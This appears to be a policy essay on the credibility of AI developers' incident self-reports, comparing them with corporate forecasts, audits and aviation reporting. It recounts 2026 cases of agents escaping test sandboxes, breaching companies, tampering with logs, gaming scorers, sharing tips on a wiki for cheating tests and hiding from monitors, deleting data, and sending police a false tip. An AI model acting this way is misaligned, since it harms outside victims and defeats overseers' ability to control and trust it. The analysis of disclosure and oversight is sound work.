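*Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) studied 23,822 forecasts by American companies from 1996 to 2008. In the three days around the announcement, share prices fell by 10.9% on average for the fifth of forecasts that were furthest below analysts' expectations, and rose by 3.8% for the fifth that were furthest above. The gap between the two groups was about three percentage points wider for companies whose past forecasts had been the most accurate.

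Investors pay attention to a company's record, and they may even rely on it too much. After a surprising forecast, share prices kept moving in the direction of the surprise for months, and they moved further if the company had a poor record. Ng and colleagues conclude that investors had given those forecasts too little weight. Outsiders might likewise be slow to believe an AI developer that starts reporting honestly after some bad reports.

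But investors may reward consistency more than accuracy. *Management Forecast Consistency* (Hilary, Hsu and Wang, 2014) compares a manager whose forecasts are always three cents too low with one whose forecasts are one cent too high or too low at random. The first manager's forecasts are less accurate but more useful, because investors know to expect 51 cents when the forecast is 48.

In a study of 6,813 quarterly forecasts, a manager's consistency affected share prices and analysts' estimates two to five times as much as accuracy did. The effect of accuracy was usually no longer statistically significant after controlling for consistency. These managers had a reputation for being predictable, which is not the same as being honest. Outsiders could correct for a developer that always exaggerated its safety results by the same amount, but only if they learned the true results often enough to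 measure the exaggeration.

Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that company managers slant their forecasts to suit their own incentives when the bias is harder for investors to detect.

Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) report in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements* that companies that pay more for audits issue more frequent, specific and accurate forecasts. Better auditing might therefore make forecasts more honest, even though auditors examine the accounts rather than the forecasts. However, companies choose how much auditing to buy, so the audits may not be the cause.

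*Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* (Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem by studying companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed. These companies then issued more frequent and more precise forecasts. But *The forward-looking disclosures of corporate managers* found that statements about the future in annual reports became less common between 2001 and 2009, possibly because a 2002 law had made companies more transparent. Neither study tested whether the companies' statements were true.

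### Confidential reports in aviation

Many near misses in the air do no damage, so if the crew says nothing, nobody else may hear of them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which doesn't depend on anyone's public reputation. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence.

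NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it generally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person has no recent violations.

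The public never learns who sent a report, so a pilot gains no public credit for honesty. The system instead changes what pilots gain or lose by reporting. Immunity reduces the extra harm to a pilot from reporting a real incident, which is one side of Luo and Wolitzky's condition for honesty, and the waiver gives pilots something to gain. The waiver is most valuable to a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the mistake, so confidential reporting may work best when there is also some risk that others will discover it.

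People have sent NASA well over a million reports, but nobody knows what share of all incidents this represents. NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, its database cannot show how common a problem is. The number of reports of a problem is at best a minimum, and it may rise because there are more incidents or because people are more willing to report them. The reports are still useful for finding hazards, because even one good account of a confusing runway sign can get the sign changed.

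### Does honesty rise with exposure?

In general, reporting seems more honest where the truth comes out more often. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings on a large scale when hardly anyone rechecked them, while managers whose forecasts are always later compared with actual results have track records that investors find useful. But a false pollution reading, an unreported injury and a slanted forecast are different failings, so the cases can't be placed on a single scale.

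The industries also differ in many ways besides exposure. The plants in Gujarat paid their own auditors, eBay sellers could change their names, and shareholders can sue the managers of listed companies. Any of these differences could explain why one group was more honest than another.

Comparisons within one industry are more convincing because they avoid most of these differences. eBay sellers' ratings predicted whether a genuine card would arrive but not its condition, which buyers could seldom judge. Managers slanted their forecasts more when the bias was harder to detect. The Gujarat experiment supports the same conclusion, although it changed how auditors were paid and assigned as well as the risk of a recheck.

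Even these studies miss some concealment. About three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no audit in a given year, so there was no report to check. Boden and Ozonoff could only estimate the number of injuries that appeared on neither list, and studies of forecasts leave out managers who withheld bad news by issuing no forecast. The data therefore probably make self-reporting look more honest than it is.

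AI safety reporting has something in common with each case:

| Case | What AI reporting shares with it | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | A developer can often choose its own outside evaluators | A technician can repeat a chimney reading with standard equipment, but many safety claims have no standard test |
| Injury logs | Victims may hold evidence that nobody compares with the developer's reports | No compensation system routinely records AI incidents |
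| Baseball cards | Customers notice some failures but cannot judge hidden qualities | A large developer cannot easily start again under a new name |
| Earnings forecasts | The same few companies report repeatedly to the same audience | No audited figure later shows whether most safety claims were true |
| Aviation reports | Near misses are informative, and often only insiders know about them | There are so few leading developers that readers might identify one from an anonymous report |

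The best comparison depends on what the developer is reporting. If a model breaks into another company's system, that company may have its own record, as the compensation system does for many injuries. If a model misbehaves during an internal test, outsiders are likely to hear of it only from the developer or its staff. Aviation is the closer parallel there, and some people have proposed similar legal protection for AI developers that report problems. A claim that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe is more like a claim about the condition of an ungraded card, but a professional grader can settle the card's condition for $20, and no such service exists for the claim about the model.

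## What AI developers have reported, and how the rest came out

Between July and October 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their models entering or misusing other people's computer systems. Outsiders had already made some of these events public. In others, even the people whose systems the models entered had not noticed. The cases give a rough idea of how often an incident becomes public without the developer's help, and of how developers behave when they can expect an incident to become public and when they can't.

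### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The models worked as agents, acting by themselves over many steps, in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Starting on July 8, some of the agents got out through flaws in the server that supplied them with software. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published six weeks later.

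Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model was involved. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alarm alerted its security staff to strange activity on OpenAI's servers. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.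 OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

OpenAI published the connection one day after finding it, which is fast, but by then it had little choice. Hugging Face held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that Hugging Face had already suspected a frontier lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. A developer acting only out of self-interest would very probably have disclosed the connection too.

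The first announcement also made OpenAI look more alert than it had been. Its security team had detected later activity on OpenAI's own servers, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had published. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that the team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", from which a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the break-in. By July 25, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) had corrected that impression, citing people familiar with the investigation, and OpenAI's report confirmed the order of events in August.

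On July 28, the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of Modal's customers (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI updated its statement the same day to say that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests.

The update also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report added that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model had retaken administrator control of one of OpenAI's own servers. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. The statements can both be true, because the second is about OpenAI's systems rather than Hugging Face's. But someone who had read only the July update would have had a more favorable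 impression of the coming model. According to Axios, OpenAI was seeking US government approval at the time to release its most powerful model, so bad news could have been unusually damaging that month.

The most embarrassing facts in the August report concern the weeks before the attack. In May, agents without internet access began leaving one another notes on the software server. By May 26 some had found a way online, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet use. On June 27 an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. It took the server offline, fixed what it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but the agents got out again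 the next day.

No outsider could have learned any of this from public traces, and it is just what a plaintiff would want to know, so its publication is the best evidence of candour in the episode. But OpenAI had reason to think some of it would come out anyway. People familiar with the investigation had talked to Reuters, the security firm CrowdStrike was checking the findings, and three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had been reading the agents' transcripts.

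OpenAI said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood, outside organizations that had the raw transcripts, found a more troubling motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce an answer to any task, and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honestly earned. They also put a lot of work into tampering with the logs of their own actions.

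Three people carried out the review for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so they did not examine the events of May and June. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what their report noted. Redwood Research called the review an excellent precedent.

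OpenAI's report gave readers little raw evidence. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report contained no code and left out both the prompt OpenAI had given the agents and the example messages its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, included code and evidence from its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that Delangue had asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents did.

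### A wiki that nobody was reading

In another case from the same year, OpenAI did not disclose an incident until others had made it public. For about two months, agents that OpenAI appears to have been testing used DseWiki, a German wiki about programming, to swap tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

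The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, made these findings without OpenAI's help and published them on September 4. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The group also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

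Reuters reported the story the same day, with a more serious allegation from unnamed employees, who said that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident on September 5 but did not say when it had learned of it. Gizmodo took the wording as an apparent admission that the company had known well before the Reuters story.

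OpenAI said in its defence that it had regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system does not do what people intended, and that it had already shared similar cases. It also argued that the industry had no standard for reporting them. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts part of this defence. The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, while a dormant wiki full of posts looked more like a research finding and doesn't clearly fit any category of the European reporting code that OpenAI has signed. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

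The defence is weaker for OpenAI's response to two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar. After the Hugging Face breach, they had written to ask whether OpenAI knew of any similar cases. Ryan said that it refused to answer, and similar cases did exist. Under Grossman's model of the apple seller, outsiders should assume the worst from such a refusal. They should infer less from it under Dye's model, because a company with nothing to hide might also refuse on its lawyers' advice.

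The wiki case also shows that evidence can be public and still go largely unnoticed. Anyone could read the posts, but the wiki had received only about twenty edits in the previous decade, so hardly anyone was looking. Its moderators began deleting pages in June, almost three months before the public heard about it. An independent researcher in Germany started finding more sites within a few hours of the first story, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Within five days, researchers had found at least twelve more, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

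In the models of noisy checking, each secret has its own separate chance of coming out. In practice, after one exposure, people know where to look, and every similar secret, at that company and at its rivals, becomes much more likely to come out. This gives an opportunist a reason to confess the rest quickly. On September 16, eleven days after confirming the wiki incident, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

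OpenAI had stayed quiet about a security failure before. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online chat room where its employees discussed their work. Managers told the staff at a meeting that April but decided not to tell the public. Outsiders could not have discovered the breach from a web page. It came out in July 2024, when people with knowledge of it spoke to the *New York Times*, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*.

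### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic published incidents that the victims had not noticed, so fear of exposure is a less likely motive. But it went back through its own hacking tests only after OpenAI's admission on July 21 prompted it to, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started on July 23, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It began notifying those affected on July 27 and published on July 30.

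In each test, Anthropic had told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application.

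The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected anything. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic still had to tell the repository's operators about the incident. When a model gets in with a weak password and leaves quietly, independent discovery within three months seems unlikely.

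Anthropic hadn't discovered them either. The records had been in its own files for up to three months, and it acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly. In the reporting game, the developer always knows what happened and chooses only whether to disclose it, but a real developer can also choose how hard to look. If it never reads its logs, it can publish an all-clear every quarter without lying, and anyone who checked later would find an honest mistake.

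On September 9 Anthropic published a longer assessment that made the July report look too kind in several ways:

- There had been a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting material for METR to review.
- The July report had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic now thought that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the targets were real.
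- In July the company had drawn some comfort from the fact that its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the test from various points, the model usually carried on with the attack, so the stop may have been luck.
- The July account of the attack on the similarly named company mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of a database. The September one says that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

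Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also reported that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe as these four.

Public corrections that make a company look worse are better evidence of honesty than the original confession, since a company that only wanted credit for confessing could have stopped in July. But these corrections are weaker evidence because METR was about to see the transcripts. Anthropic's agreement gave METR's investigators eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to employees who could share confidential information, so they might well have found the January case and the deleted records themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting them, but once it had, even an opportunistic company would have had reason to correct the record.

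The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported one of the worst episodes involving an Anthropic model before Anthropic did. On August 4 it published an account of its trials of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model had taken actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23. Anthropic could not have kept the episode secret, because the institute had run the test and held the records.

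### The Philadelphia tip

On October 9 Anthropic reported a set of milder incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic did not name any of the organisations, partly at their request, and said that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

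One organisation identified itself. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that on July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing tasks on random web pages. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page had not given any description.

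The police had received the tip in July without knowing what it was. Their system marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Without Anthropic's report, probably nobody would have connected one spam message with an AI company. This is therefore the clearest case of a developer disclosing something that outsiders were very unlikely to find.

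It also took 83 days to reach the public. During that time Anthropic published its September assessment, in which it said it had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. That statement was consistent with an invented murder tip, because Anthropic considered the October cases much less severe. But a reader in September could not have known how many less severe cases there were. A developer that sets its own threshold for what to mention can leave out a good deal and still be truthful.

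### What companies said about training data

Training data leaves fewer traces than a break-in, and some of the best checks on what developers say about it have come from authors suing over copyright. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, its model card said the training data came from publicly available information on the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from contractors and data Anthropic had generated itself. That August, a group of authors sued the company in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books in 2021 and 2022 for a central library, from which it chose texts to train models. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

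The judge's order did not prove the model card false. The card's description is so broad that almost nothing could contradict it, much as no card in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment could disprove a claim of two stars. The order also came about 16 quarters after the first large downloads. At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a penalty that far away counts for less than a fifth of its face value.

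Meta disclosed more about its training data at first than it did later. In its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model, it listed the training sources and their sizes, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Writers who sued Meta that July, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, cited this list in their complaint. In the Llama 2 paper, published the same month, Meta said little more than that the data was publicly available and did not come from its own products. Documents from the case later showed that Meta had gone on to use LibGen, a pirate library with millions of books. Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in March 2025 that employees had discussed precautions, including not citing such data publicly.

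The Llama 2 paper appeared very soon after the suit, so Meta may have decided to say less before anyone sued. Still, other companies could see that a detailed list had led to a lawsuit. That may partly explain why Wan and colleagues still found training data among the most opaque subjects in their 2025 transparency index.

### What a confession is worth

| Event | Who noticed first | Who published first | Time until the public knew |
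|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 3 days (8 for OpenAI's role) |
| Posts on the German wiki | The wiki's moderators | Outside researchers and Reuters | Almost 3 months after the first deletions |
| Three break-ins by Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 4 months |
| January break-in by Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 8 months |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic | 12 weeks |
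| OpenAI chat-room hack | OpenAI | *New York Times* | Over a year |

The table can include only events that became public, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden. It probably overstates the exposure rate and makes the developers look better than they are.

An honest developer confesses to whatever it finds. An opportunist compares the damage from confessing with the risk of getting caught. Suppose a confession does damage *c*, and that exposure after a cover-up does the same damage plus an extra amount *e*. The opportunist then confesses if

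*q* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *e*),

where *q* is the chance that the incident would come out anyway. If getting caught is twice as bad as confessing, it confesses when *q* is at least one half. If getting caught is ten times as bad, 10% is enough.

A confession is stronger evidence of honesty when an opportunist would have been less likely to make it. Suppose 100 developers have the same incident, and the 20 honest ones all confess. If nine in ten of the 80 opportunists also confess, there are 92 confessions, and a developer that confesses has a 22% chance of being honest, barely above the original 20%. If only one in ten opportunists confesses, there are 28 confessions and the chance is 71%.

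OpenAI's announcement of July 21 belongs near the first figure. Anthropic's report of July 30 deserves more credit, since the victims hadn't noticed, but not as much as 71% would suggest. After July 21 outsiders had good reason to ask every developer whether the same thing had happened there, and Anthropic's testing partner also knew the answer. Admitting to an incident had also become less damaging, because a rival had just admitted to a worse one. Anthropic's report ended with a list of differences between the two cases, most of them in Anthropic's favour.

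The delay between discovery and publication would be a better test. An honest developer should take about as long to report an incident that nobody else could find as one that a victim is already investigating. OpenAI took one day to report the incident that Hugging Face was investigating. If Reuters' sources are right, it had said nothing publicly about the wiki incident after several weeks, when apparently nobody else was investigating it. Both cases involve the same company in the same summer, which rules out many other explanations for the difference, but not OpenAI's own, that the wiki incident was less serious. The test needs pairs of similarly serious incidents and the date the developer first knew of each. Anthropic gave that date for the July incidents, but OpenAI has not given it for the wiki incident.

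Outsiders could also look for reports that did real damage to the developer and disclosed something outsiders had no other evidence of. OpenAI's account of the June decision to let the test continue comes closest, followed by the Philadelphia tip. Many small confessions are no substitute, because in Sobel's model an opportunist would have made them too. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a developer's character from six mild reports published together after a scandal, though researchers may find the reports useful.

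None of this shows which type either company is. Most of the damaging disclosures came when a victim, a reporter, a government tester or an invited reviewer already had the records or was about to get them. This fits the theory's prediction that companies tell the truth when they expect to be exposed, but an honest type would have produced much the same pattern of disclosures.

### How outsiders responded

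A developer's choice also depends on *e*, the extra damage from getting caught. This in turn depends on whether outsiders treat a company that confesses better than one that someone else exposes. Outsiders' responses in 2026 were mixed.

Other companies and researchers were lenient with those who came forward. Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and OpenAI's announcement included a friendly statement from him. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing. Some outside experts were harsher about the terms OpenAI had set for the METR and Redwood review. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told *Fortune* that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for their access.

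Public authorities mostly responded to the harm. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. They might have done the same however the news came out. In response to the wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed, Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House, and critics called for mandatory reporting. These responses penalize OpenAI to some degree, but so far they are mainly threats.

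The Philadelphia case shows how easily honest reporting can go unrewarded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police publicly criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip and called the delay unacceptable. Their complaint about the delay was reasonable, but a developer that had deleted the record and said nothing would have faced no criticism. If outsiders want developers to report incidents that outsiders could never find, they have to make sure that developers fare better by reporting late than by never reporting.

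The press did something similar with OpenAI's August report. OpenAI had volunteered that it missed warnings in May and June, and the same day Axios ran the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reporters can hardly ignore such facts, but this means the most candid parts of a report are also the ones that harm the developer most.

The reactions of customers and investors are much harder to interpret. Customers and investors learn of the incident and the company's candour at the same time, so a lost contract or a fall in the share price could be a reaction to either. Separating the two would require comparing incidents that companies disclosed themselves with similar ones that outsiders exposed, and there are still only a handful of each. Investors may also hear little through official channels, since Allmendinger and colleagues could match fewer than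 2% of the incidents they studied to companies' securities filings.

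## Audits, data proofs and penalties

A developer that reports an incident nobody else could have found may fare worse than one that keeps quiet. Governments can fine developers that conceal incidents and give legal protection to those that report them, or they can make it more likely that someone finds out.

### Fines and safe harbours

Let *g* be what the developer gains this quarter by concealing an incident instead of reporting it. Let *V* be the value of outsiders' future trust, and *F* the fine if a check exposes the concealment. The developer gets *g* for certain, and with probability *q* it loses *V* + *F*. Honesty is therefore at least as good if

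*q* ≥ *g* / (*V* + *F*).

In an ordinary quarter of the running example, *g* is 1 and *V* is 9, so without a fine the exposure rate must be at least 1/9. A fine of 9 halves that minimum to 1/18.

If a quarter has a worse incident, and lawsuits would lower the developer's payoff from admitting it by a further 2, concealment gains the developer 3 and *q* has to be at least 1/3. This threshold assumes that the bad quarter is a one-off. If every honest report lowered the payoff by an extra 2, the developer would get −1 a quarter from honesty and would have no future gains from honesty to protect.

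A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports. If it removes the whole of the further 2, the requirements are:

| | No fine | Fine of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary incident** | 11% | 6% |
| **Worse incident, no safe harbour** | 33% | 17% |
| **Worse incident, safe harbour** | 11% | 6% |

Without the safe harbour, the fine would have to be 18 to lower the requirement for the worse incident to 11%. In general, reducing the loss from an admission by 1 has the same effect as raising the fine by 1/*q*, which is 10 at an exposure rate of 10% and 100 at a rate of 1%. Safe harbours are therefore most useful for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover, which are also the ones they most need developers to report.

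At an exposure rate of 0, no fine can deter concealment. The safe harbour fails too, because the developer still gains 1 by concealing. To remove that gain, outsiders would have to treat a developer at least as well after bad news as after a successful cover-up, and few customers would do that.

Large fines also hurt honest developers when checks make mistakes. If a check wrongly accuses an honest developer in one quarter out of ten, a fine of 9 costs the developer an average of 0.9 per quarter, almost everything it earns by being honest.

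Critics of safe harbours usually object that companies have less reason to avoid mistakes if admitting them does little damage, and that victims lose their compensation. A narrower rule would address much of this. It could bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue on other evidence, and it could exclude the gravest harms, as the aviation scheme excludes accidents and crimes. But it would also protect the developer less, because the report would still alert victims and the press. If the rule removes only half of the further 2, the requirement is 22% instead of 11%. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which seems right because nobody has measured how much they would reduce the damage an admission does to the developer.

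### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its threshold for an incident is high. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, a "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An incident without actual harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

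California said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agents had tampered with records of their own actions, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer, but the law also requires an increase in catastrophic risk. The breach therefore created no duty to report under the best-known AI safety law in the United States, even though it was the year's best-known AI incident.

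The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. If outsiders' trust is worth $10 million a quarter to a developer, the maximum fine for one violation is a tenth of that (*F* = 0.1), which lowers the required exposure rate only from 11.1% to 11.0%.

The public cannot read the incident reports, which makes an admission less damaging to the developer, much as a safe harbour does, but this secrecy also weakens the law further. If the state learns of a concealment and tells nobody, the developer risks only *F* and keeps *V*. An *F* of 0.1 deters almost no concealment. Outsiders could withdraw their trust only after the attorney general sued or passed the information on.

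European Union rules cover more models than California's. Developers must report serious incidents involving models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines on incidents is binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents.

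Other American states have copied California's law with changes. IAPP's *The new frontier* notes that New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, has a shorter reporting deadline but lacks SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

Federal guidance published in October 2026 has a much lower threshold, but it is voluntary. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside is affected. That seems to cover the case of an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The guidance also covers near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

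GovAI wants mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Near misses should be more common than disasters, so outsiders would notice sooner if a developer reported suspiciously few. But they would still need some idea of how many to expect, and near misses inside a company leave even fewer traces than break-ins.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. An honest developer might want this because a wider reporting duty would make its rivals report incidents that it already reports. But a developer that had just been exposed very publicly might want it too, so the request is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is an honest developer.

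### Auditors and their clients

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

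The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

An auditor of this kind can check whether alarms go off and whether staff respond to them, if the company opens its systems. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and there is no published deadline for showing them to anyone else. An audit that only the board reads could make the models safer, but it would do little to raise the exposure rate.

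Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could accept a narrow scope or judge controls it had helped to design, and customers might mistake its report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the objection still holds.

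The usual defence of auditors paid by their clients is that they have their own reputations to protect. Suppose an auditor has ten equally valuable clients and would lose one by writing a critical report about it. If it wrote a lenient report instead, it would lose all ten if exposed and none otherwise, so honesty is at least as good for the auditor when the chance of exposure is at least 1/10. With two clients the chance would have to be at least 1/2, and with one client exposure would have to be certain. A large firm with many other clients therefore has much more reason to be honest than a small specialist that depends on one AI developer, though the specialist may be the only one that understands the models.

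This defence failed with Arthur Andersen, which had thousands of clients to lose and still approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The partners who handle one big client may care more about keeping it than about the rest of the firm. The calculation also holds only if the other clients want a strict auditor, and the polluting plants in Gujarat preferred lenient ones. Auditors there reported more honestly after researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and how often someone rechecked their work. A common fund paid the auditors for about half of the 473 plants in the experiment, and one could do the same for six AI companies. Finding enough qualified auditors to assign at random would be harder.

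### Evaluators, employees and investigators

Evaluators who work inside a company can read raw transcripts and talk to staff, so they can check claims for which there is no evidence outside the company. The company has to give up staff time and risk leaks, and it usually decides what the evaluators see. METR's reviewers, for example, examined only the week that OpenAI had chosen. An evaluation is considerably more useful to outsiders when the evaluator can choose the dates.

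Grave incidents are too rare for evaluators to solve the base-rate problem by reading a small random sample of a developer's records. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If each had appeared in a single run, an evaluator reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Evaluators need software that searches all the records and a way to test how much it misses, such as planting fake incidents.

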